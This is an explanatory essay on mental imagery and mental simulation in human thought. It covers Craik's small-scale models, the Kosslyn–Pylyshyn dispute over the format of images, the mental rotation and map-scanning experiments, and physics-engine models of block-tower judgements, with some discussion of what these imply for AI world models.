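# Mental Imagery and Mental Simulation in Human Thought, and What They Imply for AI Architecture

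## What mental imagery and mental simulation are

Mental imagery is a perception-like representation of something that is not reaching the senses at the time. Psychologists use it to explain how most people work out how many windows their home has, which is by picturing the rooms one after another and counting. Mental simulation is working out what would happen by stepping an internal model of a situation forward. Many psychologists think people do this when they predict whether a tall stack of plates will fall if somebody adds one more. Both ideas now figure in a debate about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs something like them to cope with the range of problems that people can.

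### Images without simulation, and simulation without images

*Mental Imagery*, Bence Nanay's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adopts the definition now usual in psychology and neuroscience, that imagery is perceptual representation not directly triggered by sensory input. If a friend's voice on the telephone brings her face to mind, the face counts as imagery because the sound triggered the visual processing and no light from her face reached the eye. A tune stuck in one's head also counts, even though nobody chose to start it. Imagery is therefore not limited to vision, and it differs from imagination, which is typically deliberate.

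This definition does not require conscious experience. Early psychologists such as Francis Galton and Wilhelm Wundt had defined imagery by how it feels, which made the concept suspect once behaviourism dominated psychology. Under the newer definition, a woman whose early visual cortex represents a triangle while her eyes are closed has imagery, whatever she reports. Nanay argues that such imagery can be unconscious because perception can be. People with blindsight are not conscious of what is in front of them, yet it influences their behaviour, and he sees no reason to set a higher bar for imagery. It is a separate question whether people with aphantasia, the absence or near absence of voluntary conscious imagery, have unconscious images, and Blomkvist writes in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* that researchers still do not know. The definition is also very broad. When a cat sits behind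 a picket fence, the visual system fills in the hidden parts of the animal, and Nanay counts that as imagery, though some philosophers object.

Hamrick (2017), in *Metareasoning and Mental Simulation*, defines simulation as the repeated application of a model of what will happen next, in time or in logic. This definition leaves the format open. Simulating the plates means starting from each plate's position and tilt, working out the state of the stack a moment later, and repeating the step from that new state until the stack has settled or fallen. A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games, works this way. It stores objects with shapes, masses and velocities, and updates them with a rule. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes this rule as computing the complete state of the world at time $T+\Delta$ from the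 complete state at time $T$. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people judge real stacks of dishes with an approximate physics engine in the head, and the term "physics engine" is now used for that theory as well as for the programs.

Imagery can occur without simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* asks what shape a beagle's ears are. Most people will picture the dog, and nothing in the picture has to move. Simulation without imagery is easiest to find in machines, since a physics engine can compute how the plates fall as lists of numbers and never draw a frame. In people, the likeliest example is the control of movement. To catch a falling cup, the hand has to go where the cup will be, and Hamrick's thesis reports strong evidence that the motor system makes forward predictions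 of this kind. Her later review, *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (2019), states that those predictions must finish within a tenth of a second to be useful, which leaves little time to contemplate a picture. The thesis also raises the possibility that people with aphantasia run simulations perfectly well and access the results without experiencing any images, but it offers no experiment that shows this.

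People can also predict without simulating. Davis and Marcus describe an experiment by Schwartz and Black in which people saw two meshing gears, one with a knob on its rim and the other with a matching groove, and had to say whether the knob would meet the groove when the gears turned. They could picture the gears turning, or they could compare the length of rim from the contact point to the knob with the length from the contact point to the groove. Meshed gears pass equal lengths of rim, so the knob and groove will meet only if those lengths match. Picturing the rotation should take longer the further the gears have to turn, while comparing lengths should take about the same time at any angle. The response times largely fitted these predictions. Because both methods can give the right answer, a correct prediction is only weak evidence of which one a person used.

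Researchers differ on where imagery ends and simulation begins. Moulton and Kosslyn (2009), in *Imagining Predictions*, argue that all imagery is simulation, because its main function is to answer "what if" questions by making the likely consequences of a situation explicit. On their view, picturing the kitchen to count its windows would presumably be simulating a look round it. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary whose expert contributors all endorsed its entry on simulation, also defines the term broadly, as running any process outside the setting that normally triggers it, which includes perceptual imagery. The narrower definition, which requires stepping forward, is more useful for questions about machines because it names an operation that engineers can build and experimenters can look for.

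### Depictive and propositional formats

Suppose that somebody has in mind a red apple on a green table. The information could take the form of a grid of points, with a round patch of red ones above a broad band of green ones. It could also take a form closer to language:

ON(apple, table), RED(apple), GREEN(table)

The grid is a depictive representation and the list of expressions is a propositional one. Kirby and Kosslyn (1990) explain the difference in *Thinking Visually*. A depictive representation has one class of symbol, the point, and one way of combining points, which is to place them side by side. Each of its parts corresponds to a part of the object, so half of the red patch depicts half of the apple. The relative distances between its parts also correspond to distances between the parts of the object. A propositional representation can have any number of classes of symbol. Explicit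 rules govern how the symbols combine, and the representation's meaning depends entirely on how someone or something interprets them. Half of an expression such as ON(apple, table) does not stand for any particular part of the scene.

Each format makes different things easy. Kirby and Kosslyn ask what shape the enclosed space in a capital A has. Anyone who can form the image can see that it is a triangle, whereas a description gives the answer only if someone has stored it there. The same holds for relations between objects. Ten objects on a table make 45 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, and a picture contains all of these without listing any. A description, however, can leave things unspecified. ON(apple, table) is true wherever the apple lies on the table, while a picture has to show the apple in a particular place.

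Introspection cannot settle which format the brain uses for mental images. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a box that displays a crude image of a rabbit on its surface. The image might come from something pictorial, such as a slide in a projector inside the box, or from a computer that switches pixels on and off according to strings of 0s and 1s. A person who reports a picture in the mind's eye is describing only the surface of the box. The psychologists Stephen Kosslyn, who held that images are depictive, and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that they are propositional, could therefore agree about the experience and still argue for decades about what underlies it.

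Some representations are neither clearly depictive nor clearly propositional. A physics engine, for example, records the plates as coordinates, sizes and angles. This record isn't a picture, but the distance between any two plates can be calculated from it. Hamrick concludes that the choice between the two formats matters less than whether a representation captures space and the causal structure of the world, since either format can carry spatial information. That seems right for predicting how a stack will fall. It is less obviously right for a task like the capital A, where the question is what someone can get out of the representation without having planned for it.

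### Craik's small-scale model

The classic statement of the simulation idea is Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik, a Scottish psychologist, began from the fact that people can predict events by thinking. An engineer, for example, can know that a bridge will bear a train without first building the bridge. Craik divided this kind of prediction into three steps: translating an external process into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into external events.

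Machines of his time already did this. Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add oscillations of various frequencies so that their sum followed the level of the tide at a given place. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* used a model in a tank. Craik hypothesized that nervous systems do something comparable. An organism that carries in its head "a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise.

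A model in Craik's sense need not look like the thing it models. The tide predictor looks nothing like a tide, but it shares the tide's relation-structure, Craik's term for working in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. His proposal is therefore a theory of simulation that does not require pictures in the head, and the symbols he discussed at most length were words and numbers. *What are mental models?* adds that Craik thought human reasoning rested on verbal rules. It traces a more visual version of the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of the premises and performing mental experiments on it.

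Craik allowed that the mind may not work only in this way, and he called the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology scanty. He also expected every working model to break down at some point, because it differs from the process it imitates. He argued for models on practical grounds, because they are cheaper, quicker and more convenient than the real thing.

### The machine terms

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Given a description of the stack of plates, it answers in words. Many current models first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. These steps can serve as a working memory because each prediction draws on everything written so far. This procedure doesn't require a picture of the plates or a simulation of them over time, though training could have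 produced either inside the program.

A vision-language model accepts a photograph of the stack along with the question, but still answers in text. A unified multimodal model can generate images as well as read them, so it could draw the stack as it would stand half a second later and then use that drawing as input. Some researchers instead train a model to produce visual latents as it reasons, which are internal vectors (lists of numbers) that represent an image without the model drawing it. Researchers usually test whether the answer depends on those vectors by ablation, which means removing one component or signal, in this case the vectors, and checking whether the answers get worse.

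A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. Hamrick's 2019 review writes its core as a transition function,

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. Feeding each predicted state back into $T$ gives a rollout, one imagined sequence of future states. A robot that has to pull a plate from the middle of the stack could compute one rollout for each possible grip and use the grip with the best outcome, which is Craik's trial of alternatives in the form of a program. World models differ in what they step forward. Some predict the next camera image directly, and Hamrick compares these to the depictive theory of imagery. Others first convert the image into a more compact state and predict how that will change. Where the state consists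 of symbols such as ON(A, B), she sees an echo of the propositional theory.

### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments that AI needs imagination usually combine three claims. The imagery claim is that people have mental images and use them to think. The simulation claim is that human thought in general works by simulation. The design claim is that engineers should build machines that simulate, because general intelligence requires it. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

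The imagery claim is that images contribute to thinking, not just that they exist, since an image could accompany thinking without contributing to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people with aphantasia behave quite typically when they count the windows in their house or judge whether two figures match after a rotation, and it asks on these grounds whether imagery is important for human cognition. This does not refute the claim, because two people can reach the same count by different means, and the one who pictures the rooms may really be relying on the pictures. But it does mean that even sincere reports of images are not enough to show that the images contribute to thinking.

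Even if people do use images to count windows, this would lend little support to the simulation claim, because counting windows doesn't involve stepping a scene forward in time. Evidence for a physics engine in the head also need not be evidence for images. Davis and Marcus treat the older research on visualising gears and pulleys and the newer research on physics engines as two distinct bodies of work. The words "in general" also make the claim much broader. Hamrick's thesis holds that simulation takes part in almost every aspect of cognition, from perception and memory to creativity. Davis and Marcus look only at physical reasoning, where simulation should be most likely to play a large role, and conclude that it is at most a small part of a larger system. The question is open even for physical scenes. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025), a study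 of the monkey brain, describes an unresolved debate between the simulation theory and a rival theory that people rely on efficient, good-enough, rather inflexible mappings from what they see to what they expect.

The largest inference is from people to machines. Craik's reasons for having a model were that it is cheaper, faster and more convenient, and whether those reasons apply depends on what the thinker is made of. A computer may have options that a brain lacks, such as an exact formula or more training examples than anyone could meet in a lifetime. It may also benefit from simulation even if people seldom simulate. Hamrick's review reports superhuman play at Go by programs that search ahead through possible moves, a result that doesn't depend on how human players think. Go is a favourable case, though, because its rules fix exactly what follows from each move, and a program reasoning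 about a stack of plates is not given such rules. The design claim also assumes that a network won't acquire a working model of the world by learning from data, because if it did, engineers would not need to build one in. Evidence for the claim therefore has to come from machines. Systems with a simulator would have to succeed where otherwise similar systems without one fail, and keep doing so as the systems without one receive more data and training.

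## Timing experiments on mental images and the dispute over their format

People who say they solved a problem by turning an object over in their mind may be right, or the image may only have accompanied the solution. Around 1970, psychologists began to test such reports by timing people's answers. If people answer a question by moving a mental image, answers that require a longer movement should take longer.

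### Mental rotation

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler ran the best-known of these experiments at Stanford University and reported it in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). Eight adults each judged whether the two line drawings in a pair showed the same object, for 1,600 pairs. Each object was made of ten cubes joined face to face, like an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the drawings showed the same object at orientations that differed by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. In the other half, the second object was a mirror image of the first, and usually rotated as well, so that people couldn't answer by spotting a feature that only one of the objects had. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could while keeping errors low.

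For the "same" pairs, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects. It averaged about 1 second at 0° and between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person, and only 3.2% of answers were wrong. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60° per second, which gives

$$t \approx 1 + \frac{\theta}{60}$$

where $t$ is the response time in seconds and $\theta$ is the angle in degrees. A pair 40° apart should take about 1.7 seconds and a pair 120° apart about 3 seconds. The 1 second that remains at 0° covers looking at the drawings, deciding and pulling the lever. People differed a good deal in speed: somebody who needed 6 seconds at 180° was turning the object at only about 36° per second.

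Half of the "same" pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the paper, like a photograph spun on a desk. The rest differed by a turn in depth, which changes the outline of the drawing. People took no longer to judge the depth pairs. This counts against the idea that people turn a flat picture in the head, because spinning a flat picture cannot make two drawings match if they show an object from different sides. Whatever people turned must have carried information about three-dimensional shape. All eight participants said they had imagined one object rotating until it lined up with the other.

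A linear rise in response times does not by itself show that the imagined object passes through the orientations in between. Later experimenters therefore had people keep rotating a shape in their minds, then showed a test shape at the orientation the imagined one should have reached by then. Response times were about the same whatever that orientation was, even when it was new to the experiment. When the test shape appeared at a different orientation, response times rose linearly with the size of the mismatch. This is good evidence for mental simulation in the narrow sense of stepping a situation forward.

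The rise in response time with angle in the 1971 mental rotation paper is weaker evidence for a visual picture. An annotated edition of the paper on Fermat's Library mentions two later findings that complicate the picture account. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task in 1976 and argued that larger angles take longer because people look back and forth between the drawings more often. Carpenter and Eisenberg found the same rise in people blind from birth, who presumably rotate something they have felt rather than seen.

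### Scanning a memorised map

Stephen Kosslyn applied the same reasoning to distance. In 1973 he found that people take longer to "see" a part of an imagined object when it is further from the part they are attending to. But on an imagined speedboat, the route from the motor to the anchor also passes over more parts than the route from the motor to the porthole, so someone working through a memorised list of parts would show the same delay without using a mental picture.

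Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, separated the effect of distance on scanning time from the effect of the number of items scanned. They first had people picture three letters on a line, start from one end, and scan to a named letter to check whether it was a capital. The letter could be near or far, with no, one or two other letters in between. Scanning took longer with each extra letter and with greater distance, even when there were no letters in between.

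Their second experiment used a map of an imaginary island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. These seven places made 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Eleven students practised drawing the map until they could put every place within 0.64 cm of its true position. They then pictured the map, focused on one named place, and heard a second word. If the second word named a place on the island, they were to imagine a black speck flying straight to it and press a button when the speck arrived. The correlation between distance and response time was 0.97, where 1 would mean that response time increased with distance in an exact straight line.

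A third experiment varied the instructions. One group pictured the map and focused on the first place as before, but then only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the island. These people were faster, and the correlation between response time and distance dropped to 0.09. Another group zoomed in on the first place until the rest of the island no longer fitted in the image, and had to "see" the second object before answering. Nobody had mentioned scanning or a flying speck to this group, yet the correlation was 0.89. Kosslyn and his co-authors concluded that distance affects response time only when people consult their images, and that the images must therefore preserve distance.

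### Kosslyn's visual buffer

Kosslyn turned these results into a theory detailed enough to run as a computer program, which Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) presented in *On the Demystification of Mental Imagery*. The theory starts by comparing imagery to a computer drawing on a screen from stored data. The screen corresponds to the visual buffer, a short-term memory laid out as a space, which the program represents as a grid of cells. The theory holds that the same buffer also supports seeing. An image is a pattern of filled cells in this grid, so it is a depictive representation.

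Suppose that someone asks whether a car has mudflaps. The theory breaks the answer into stages:

1. Long-term memory holds no finished picture of a car. It holds records of how the car and its parts looked, along with propositional facts, such as that the rear wheel sits under the rear arch.
2. To generate the image, the system first fills in the cells for the overall shape. It then uses the stored facts to find where each further part belongs, and adds the parts that the question calls for.
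3. Interpretive procedures, which make up the "mind's eye", examine the pattern and classify bits of it, for example as a wheel or a flap.
4. If the relevant part is too small or too far from the centre, the system changes the pattern by enlarging, rotating or shifting it, and inspects it again.

Scanning belongs to the last stage. The buffer is sharpest at its centre, so to attend to another part of an image, the system slides it until that part is at the centre. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser compare this to moving a billboard under a fixed spotlight. The sliding also explains how people can scan all the way round an imagined room without reaching an edge, because the system can keep adding new material on one side as old material slides off the other.

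Several experiments support the claim that people build images out of parts. In one, people studied an array of letters, and once it was out of sight, the experimenters described it as either three rows of six or six columns of three. People who heard it described as six columns took longer to picture it, presumably because they assembled six units instead of three. In another, people learned drawings of animals whose parts were spread over one, two or five pages, and they took longer to picture the whole animal when its parts had been on more pages.

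If the grid has edges, a large enough image should spill over them. To test this, experimenters asked people to imagine walking towards an object until it no longer fitted in the image, and to estimate how far away it then seemed. Larger objects overflowed at greater distances, and for objects people had just seen in pictures, the angle the object would fill at that distance stayed roughly constant. Details also took longer to find on small images than on large ones. People who simply had to say whether cats have a given part were quicker with claws, which are more strongly associated with cats, than with the head. When they had to find the part on an image, they were quicker with the head, which is larger.

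This theory uses descriptions as well as pictures, because images have to be assembled and interpreted. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues accept an old argument that pictures alone are not enough. A picture of John sitting could represent John, his head or bent knees, and a second picture could not settle which, because it would need interpreting too. The dispute is therefore about whether there is also a picture-like display that the rest of the mind uses.

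### Pylyshyn's explanation: tacit knowledge

Zenon Pylyshyn accepted the response times but did not accept that mental images involve a picture-like display in the mind. He argued this in 1981 and extended the argument in *Mental imagery: In search of a theory* (2002).

He asks the reader to imagine a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain pattern of long and short pulses. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and their order follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The regularity comes from what the pulses represent, not from a circuit that an engineer could find in the box. The same box would produce a different regularity if it were transmitting another language.

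Pylyshyn thinks that the scanning results have the same kind of source. Everybody knows at least tacitly, even if they can't state it, that moving one's gaze across a real map takes longer over longer distances. A person asked to imagine scanning a map tries to reproduce real scanning, and so takes longer to report arriving at a distant place. On this account, the delay is evidence of what the person knows about looking at maps, not of the image's format. Pylyshyn compares this to asking someone to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If the imagined performance doesn't last about a minute, the person hasn't done what was asked.

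The account can be tested. If knowledge produces an effect, changing people's beliefs or their understanding of the task should change the effect in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs. Pylyshyn calls such effects cognitively penetrable. He and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each place, wired so that switching one on switched the previous one off. People then imagined this map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Distance did not affect how long they took. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave the compass direction to it from a second place. This required them to shift their attention to the second place, but distance again had no effect.

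These experiments show that people can use an image of a map without a delay that grows with distance, which is hard to explain if that delay is a fixed property of the imagery system. A defender of the buffer could reply that watching one light go out and another come on is not scanning, and that people might have faded one image and formed another. In the compass task, they might have worked out the direction from some other memory of the map, much as Kosslyn's quick-decision group seems to have done with the names of the places. Pylyshyn had told people to refer to their images, but they may not have done so.

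Pylyshyn also suspected that the experienced image has no causal role in thinking. Kosslyn and his colleagues had already described this possibility, comparing images to lights on the outside of a computer that flash as it adds but play no part in the calculation. Pylyshyn's example is a yellow filter laid over a blue one. Many people try to find the resulting colour by picturing the filters, but they can imagine the overlap as any colour, so the image's format cannot be what makes it green. People who know how filters combine see green, while those who don't generally see the wrong colour, so the colour in the image comes from what they already know or believe.

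This led Pylyshyn to propose what he called the null hypothesis, that thinking with images uses the same forms of representation and processes as any other thinking, and differs only in being about how things look. He offered it as a starting point until someone specifies how images are different, and admitted that he did not really believe it "in my heart of hearts". The filters make a good case for colour, but they are less persuasive when the person did not already know the answer in that form. Kosslyn and colleagues give the example of whether a horse's tail hangs below its knees, which people say they can tell only once they picture the horse. Pylyshyn could answer that the picturing merely helps them retrieve scattered facts, but even then, forming the image is at least part of how they reach the answer.

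The tacit-knowledge account is in some ways about simulation. Pylyshyn writes that people "simulate what they believe would happen" if they were looking at the real scene. On his view, a person who imagines a baseball in flight makes it curve because they have seen balls do so, whereas a picture theorist might attribute the curve to how the imagery system works. Either way, the person may be simulating the flight as it unfolds over time. The experiments can thus support mental simulation without settling the format of the image.

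### Anderson's argument about format

John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that no set of response times could settle the format of mental images. An experiment can test a representation only together with a process that operates on it, and a suitable change in the process can make up for a change in the representation.

Suppose that a theory says that people store pictures and transform them by a process $P$. Let $f$ be a rule that translates each picture into a description without losing anything the task depends on, and let $f^{-1}$ translate back. A rival theory can then store only descriptions and transform them by the process

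$$P^{*} = f \circ P \circ f^{-1}$$

which, read from right to left, translates the description into a picture, applies $P$, and translates the result back into a description. If one theory predicts a certain answer, so does the other. The rival doesn't literally have to make the detour through a picture, because any process with the same inputs and outputs as $P^{*}$ will do.

Such a rival is easy to build for rotation. A program could store the arm of cubes as a list of numbers giving the direction of each segment, then change those directions by 1° every sixtieth of a second until the list matches the one for the other drawing. With 1 second for everything else, this program takes $1 + \theta/60$ seconds, as the picture theory predicts. A second program could compare the two lists in a single calculation, which would take the same time at every angle. The straight line found in the experiments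 counts against the second program, although it uses the same format as the first. Researchers can therefore use response times to learn about the process, in this case that it takes longer for larger turns, without learning the format of what it operates on.

The formula guarantees the same answers more firmly than the same times, because translating also takes time. For some tasks, a rival theory may match the measured times only if its author sets the duration of each step by hand. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues made a version of this argument. They granted that the rotation results are not difficult to explain without pictures, but argued that picture theories had predicted them in advance, while the alternatives seemed overcomplicated and devised after the fact. That is a fair reason to prefer the more elegant theory, but it does not refute the others. The argument is also weaker if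 a different mechanism naturally produces the straight line, and Funt (1983) argued that the constraints on many simple processors working in parallel do so.

A third option is the "perceptual activity" theory, which the philosopher Nigel Thomas defends in *Are Theories of Imagery Theories of Imagination?*. On this theory, imagining a thing means going through some of the motions of perceiving it, with no inner picture or description to inspect. Anderson thought that evidence about the brain might settle the question of format where behavioural evidence could not, and much of the later dispute was about the brain.

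### Experiments meant to answer Pylyshyn

People in scanning experiments might stretch out their responses because they have been told to imagine scanning. In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker ran an experiment without mentioning images or scanning. They showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. People still took longer to answer when the dot was further from the arrow.

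This result rules out the simplest version of the objection, that people were obeying an instruction to scan. It is weaker evidence against tacit knowledge, because people correctly predicted, when asked, that more distant dots would take longer, so they had the knowledge that Pylyshyn's explanation depends on. Finke and Pinker pointed out that people had not predicted that the shortest distance would also take extra time. Pylyshyn replied that the experimenters had not expected this either, and that it probably came from a separate difficulty with attention when two things are close together.

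People in this experiment were looking at a screen, which also complicates the result. Pylyshyn argues that when people project an image onto a visible scene, they can pick out real locations in the scene and shift attention between them, so the distances belong to the scene. Allen and Kirsh (2020), in *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut*, note that studies have consistently found faster scanning when people have their eyes open and attend to something visible. Scanning experiments with and without a visible scene may therefore measure different abilities.

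Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning a mental image with scanning something visible. In their first experiment, scanning time increased with distance at similar rates in both. In the second, people formed the image from long-term memory and scanned it more slowly, but the rates for imagery and perception were still highly correlated. They took this as evidence that people represent images and visible things similarly and process them in the same way. These results are expected if imagery and perception share a buffer, but people who were good at re-creating their experience of looking would also produce similar rates.

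In *Mental imagery doesn't work like that*, their reply to Pylyshyn's 2002 article, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis maintained that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation of the results, "if it is an explanation at all". They had a point, because the account can accommodate so many results. Pylyshyn argues that as long as imagining means simulating what seeing would be like, experiments on small or blurred images must give the same results as in vision, unless people misunderstand the instructions. If every resemblance between imagery and vision fits his account, no single resemblance is much evidence for it. Testing the account requires experiments in which imagery resembles vision in some respect that people could not know about, even tacitly. Scanning times are poorly suited to this because everyone has a lifetime's experience of moving their eyes.

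### Finding something new in an image

Another kind of experiment tests whether people can discover things in their mental images. People can notice something unexpected in their own drawings, so if an image is like a drawing, they should sometimes notice something unexpected in it too. If it is a description, they should find it hard to see anything the description leaves out.

Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, published a demonstration of this in 1979. People imagine a wire cube sitting on a table, then mentally tilt it until it balances on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above. They put a fingertip where the top corner would be and point to the remaining corners with the other hand. Most people point to four places, arranged in a square halfway up. But a cube has eight corners, so six remain. Three lie a third of the way up and three two thirds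 of the way up, and the edges between them zigzag round the middle.

Someone with an accurate picture of the tilted cube could have counted the corners. Hinton concluded that people hold a structural description, in which the cube has a top face, a bottom face and upright edges, and that this description is of little use once the cube stands on a corner. The demonstration is evidence against the view that people hold an accurate three-dimensional model they can turn at will. It doesn't rule out every kind of picture, because people might describe the tilted cube wrongly and then form a good picture of the wrong shape. It also shows a limit to mental rotation. Shepard and Metzler's subjects saw both orientations, whereas here people have to work out the second one themselves.

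Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg (1985) briefly showed people an unfamiliar drawing that can be seen as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. After explaining the task with other ambiguous figures, they asked the participants to form an image of the drawing and find a second animal in the image. Nobody succeeded. The same people then drew the figure from memory and found the second animal in their own drawings. So they had remembered enough of the shape to draw a figure that showed both animals, but could see only one in the image.

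Chambers and Reisberg took this to mean that an image comes already interpreted, so an image of a duck contains nothing to reinterpret. Finke, Pinker and Martha Farah replied in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989). With their eyes closed, people listened to instructions that mentioned only letters and movements. In one example, they imagined a capital D, turned it 90° to the left, and placed a capital J beneath it. The result looks like an umbrella, with the D as its dome and the J as its handle. People who carried out the steps correctly could often name the object, but they could rarely guess it before the last step.

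This discovery refutes the claim that people can never reinterpret an image. Reversing the duck may be harder because the front of one animal is the back of the other, so people have to reassign directions as well as recognise a shape. Mary Peterson and colleagues (1992) found that some people could do even this, especially with hints about where the front might be. In a later exchange with Kosslyn, Pylyshyn still listed the claim that images are not visually reinterpreted among those he considered well documented.

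The umbrella result does not establish that images are depictive, either. Someone could describe the D as a straight edge joined to a curve, work out that the turn puts the curve on top, and recognise an umbrella from the description "dome with a hook below". This seems laborious for a person, though possible, and researchers have since used the task to test language models, which work from this kind of verbal description. Together, the demonstrations suggest that people have access to some uninterpreted shape in their images, though with a figure as detailed as the duck-rabbit they get much more of it by drawing the figure on paper.

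### What people leave out of their images

A mental image can also lack details that a picture would almost have to include. Philosophers have long discussed whether someone can imagine a striped tiger without imagining a particular number of stripes. Pylyshyn's side took such cases as evidence that mental images are not like pictures. Kosslyn's side replied that a person can look at a real tiger without knowing how many stripes it has.

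Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023), in *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, avoided that answer by asking about things that are obvious at a glance. In five studies, they asked more than 1,800 people to vividly imagine everyday scenes, such as a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then asked whether the image had included properties such as the colour of the ball and the person's hair. In the first study, according to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78% of people said that their image had lacked at least two of nine properties. The images usually included sizes and positions but often left out clothes and hair colour.

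People might say "no" when they have only forgotten, so the third study added the options "I don't know" and "I don't remember". Hardly anyone chose them. Vividness made little difference, and even people who rated their image as very vivid left out basic properties. When the last study removed the option of saying that a property was missing, 99% of people described the person's clothes, sometimes down to rips in the jeans. About 80% had said the clothes were not in the image when that option was available. In *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, Ullman (2023) thinks that people filled in the details on request without noticing, but he accepts that the data do not rule out that they had a rich image all along and failed to register parts of it.

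A follow-up with 3,895 people, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, tested that possibility. The researchers briefly showed people real pictures and recorded which properties they missed. If people were overlooking parts of a complete inner picture, these properties should have been related to the ones people leave out of their mental images, but they were not. The researchers also studied the order in which images take shape. People began with the main objects and their locations, then added physical properties, and finally colours and textures. Interrupting them did not change the order.

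These findings count against the idea that an image is like a colour photograph, in which the ball would have to be some colour, but not against every depictive format. A pencil outline shows the ball's position and size but not its colour, and in Kosslyn's theory the overall shape already comes first, with details added as needed. A list of propositions can leave out colour just as easily. Ullman prefers a third option, modelled on video game software. The program first sets up objects with sizes, positions and directions of movement, and can leave the rest blank. It can answer many questions from that record alone, and draws a picture only if necessary. He presents this as a proposal that goes beyond the data.

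All of this depends on people's reports about their own images, and the last of the five studies shows how readily those reports change with the question. The philosopher and psychologist Jorge Morales has suggested pupil responses as a more objective measure, since people's pupils respond to the brightness of what they imagine. An experimenter could ask someone to picture a lamp and see whether their pupils respond as if it were switched on.

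## How people predict physical events: the physics-engine theory

Shepard and Metzler's participants had to mentally turn a single rigid object at a steady rate. Predicting whether a stack of plates will fall is harder, because the plates push on one another and the viewer doesn't know their exact positions or weights. According to the theory of Battaglia and colleagues, perception supplies a rough estimate of the scene, a mental physics engine runs it forward several times from slightly different starting points, and the person's judgement is an average of the outcomes. If the stack collapses in most of the runs, the person thinks it will probably fall.

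### The model step by step

The researchers wrote the theory as a program and compared its answers with people's. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes the true three-dimensional position of every block and shifts each one by a small random amount. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the shift, and stands for a person's uncertainty about where the blocks are.
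2. It adds a random outside force, such as a breeze or a bump might exert. The parameter $\phi$ sets how strong this force can be.
3. It gives each block a mass. The parameter $\mu$ is the ratio between the masses of heavy and light blocks, and equals 1 when all the blocks are alike.
4. It runs this version of the scene forward in a software physics engine.
5. It records what proportion of the blocks fell.
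6. It returns to step 1, makes new random choices, and finally averages the proportions from all the runs.

In the notation of Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a chapter by several of the theory's main proponents, $\Phi^{*}$ stands for applying the engine over and over, and $Q$ for the question. With $n$ runs that start from the noisy scenes $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the judgement is

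$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q\big(\Phi^{*}(s_i)\big)$$

By changing $Q$, we can use the same runs to answer a different question, such as which way the tower will fall. The theory is attractive mainly because this would explain how people can answer many questions about an unfamiliar scene.

The program receives the tower's true layout with noise added, rather than a picture of the tower, so the theory does not explain how vision recovers the layout. In the 2013 version, all the randomness enters before the engine starts. Also in 2013, Smith and Vul asked people to predict the path of a ball that bounced around a computerised table and passed out of sight. Smith and colleagues report that a model could explain the predictions only if the ball's path also varied at random while it moved and whenever it hit a wall.

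### The block-tower experiments

In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. They judged every tower six times, and after each answer they saw what the tower did in an exact simulation. The model fitted their average ratings best when $\sigma$ was 20% of the length of a block's shorter side and $\phi$ was about as strong as a light tap. With these values, the model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.92. Ten more people who received no feedback gave almost the same average ratings, so feedback does not explain the match.

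Battaglia and colleagues then removed the noise from the model, so that it predicted perfectly what the towers would do. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.64 with people's ratings. People were right about 66% of the time, and the noisy model made some of the same mistakes. For example, one tower stood, but almost any small shift of its blocks would have brought it down. People rated it among the least stable.

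The noise-free model also runs simulations, so its poor fit shows that people are uncertain but doesn't show that they simulate. A better test compares the noisy simulation model with one that bases its predictions on a tower's appearance, using a learned combination of features such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. The appearance-based model fitted people's answers less well in all five experiments and in a follow-up where every tower had the same height.

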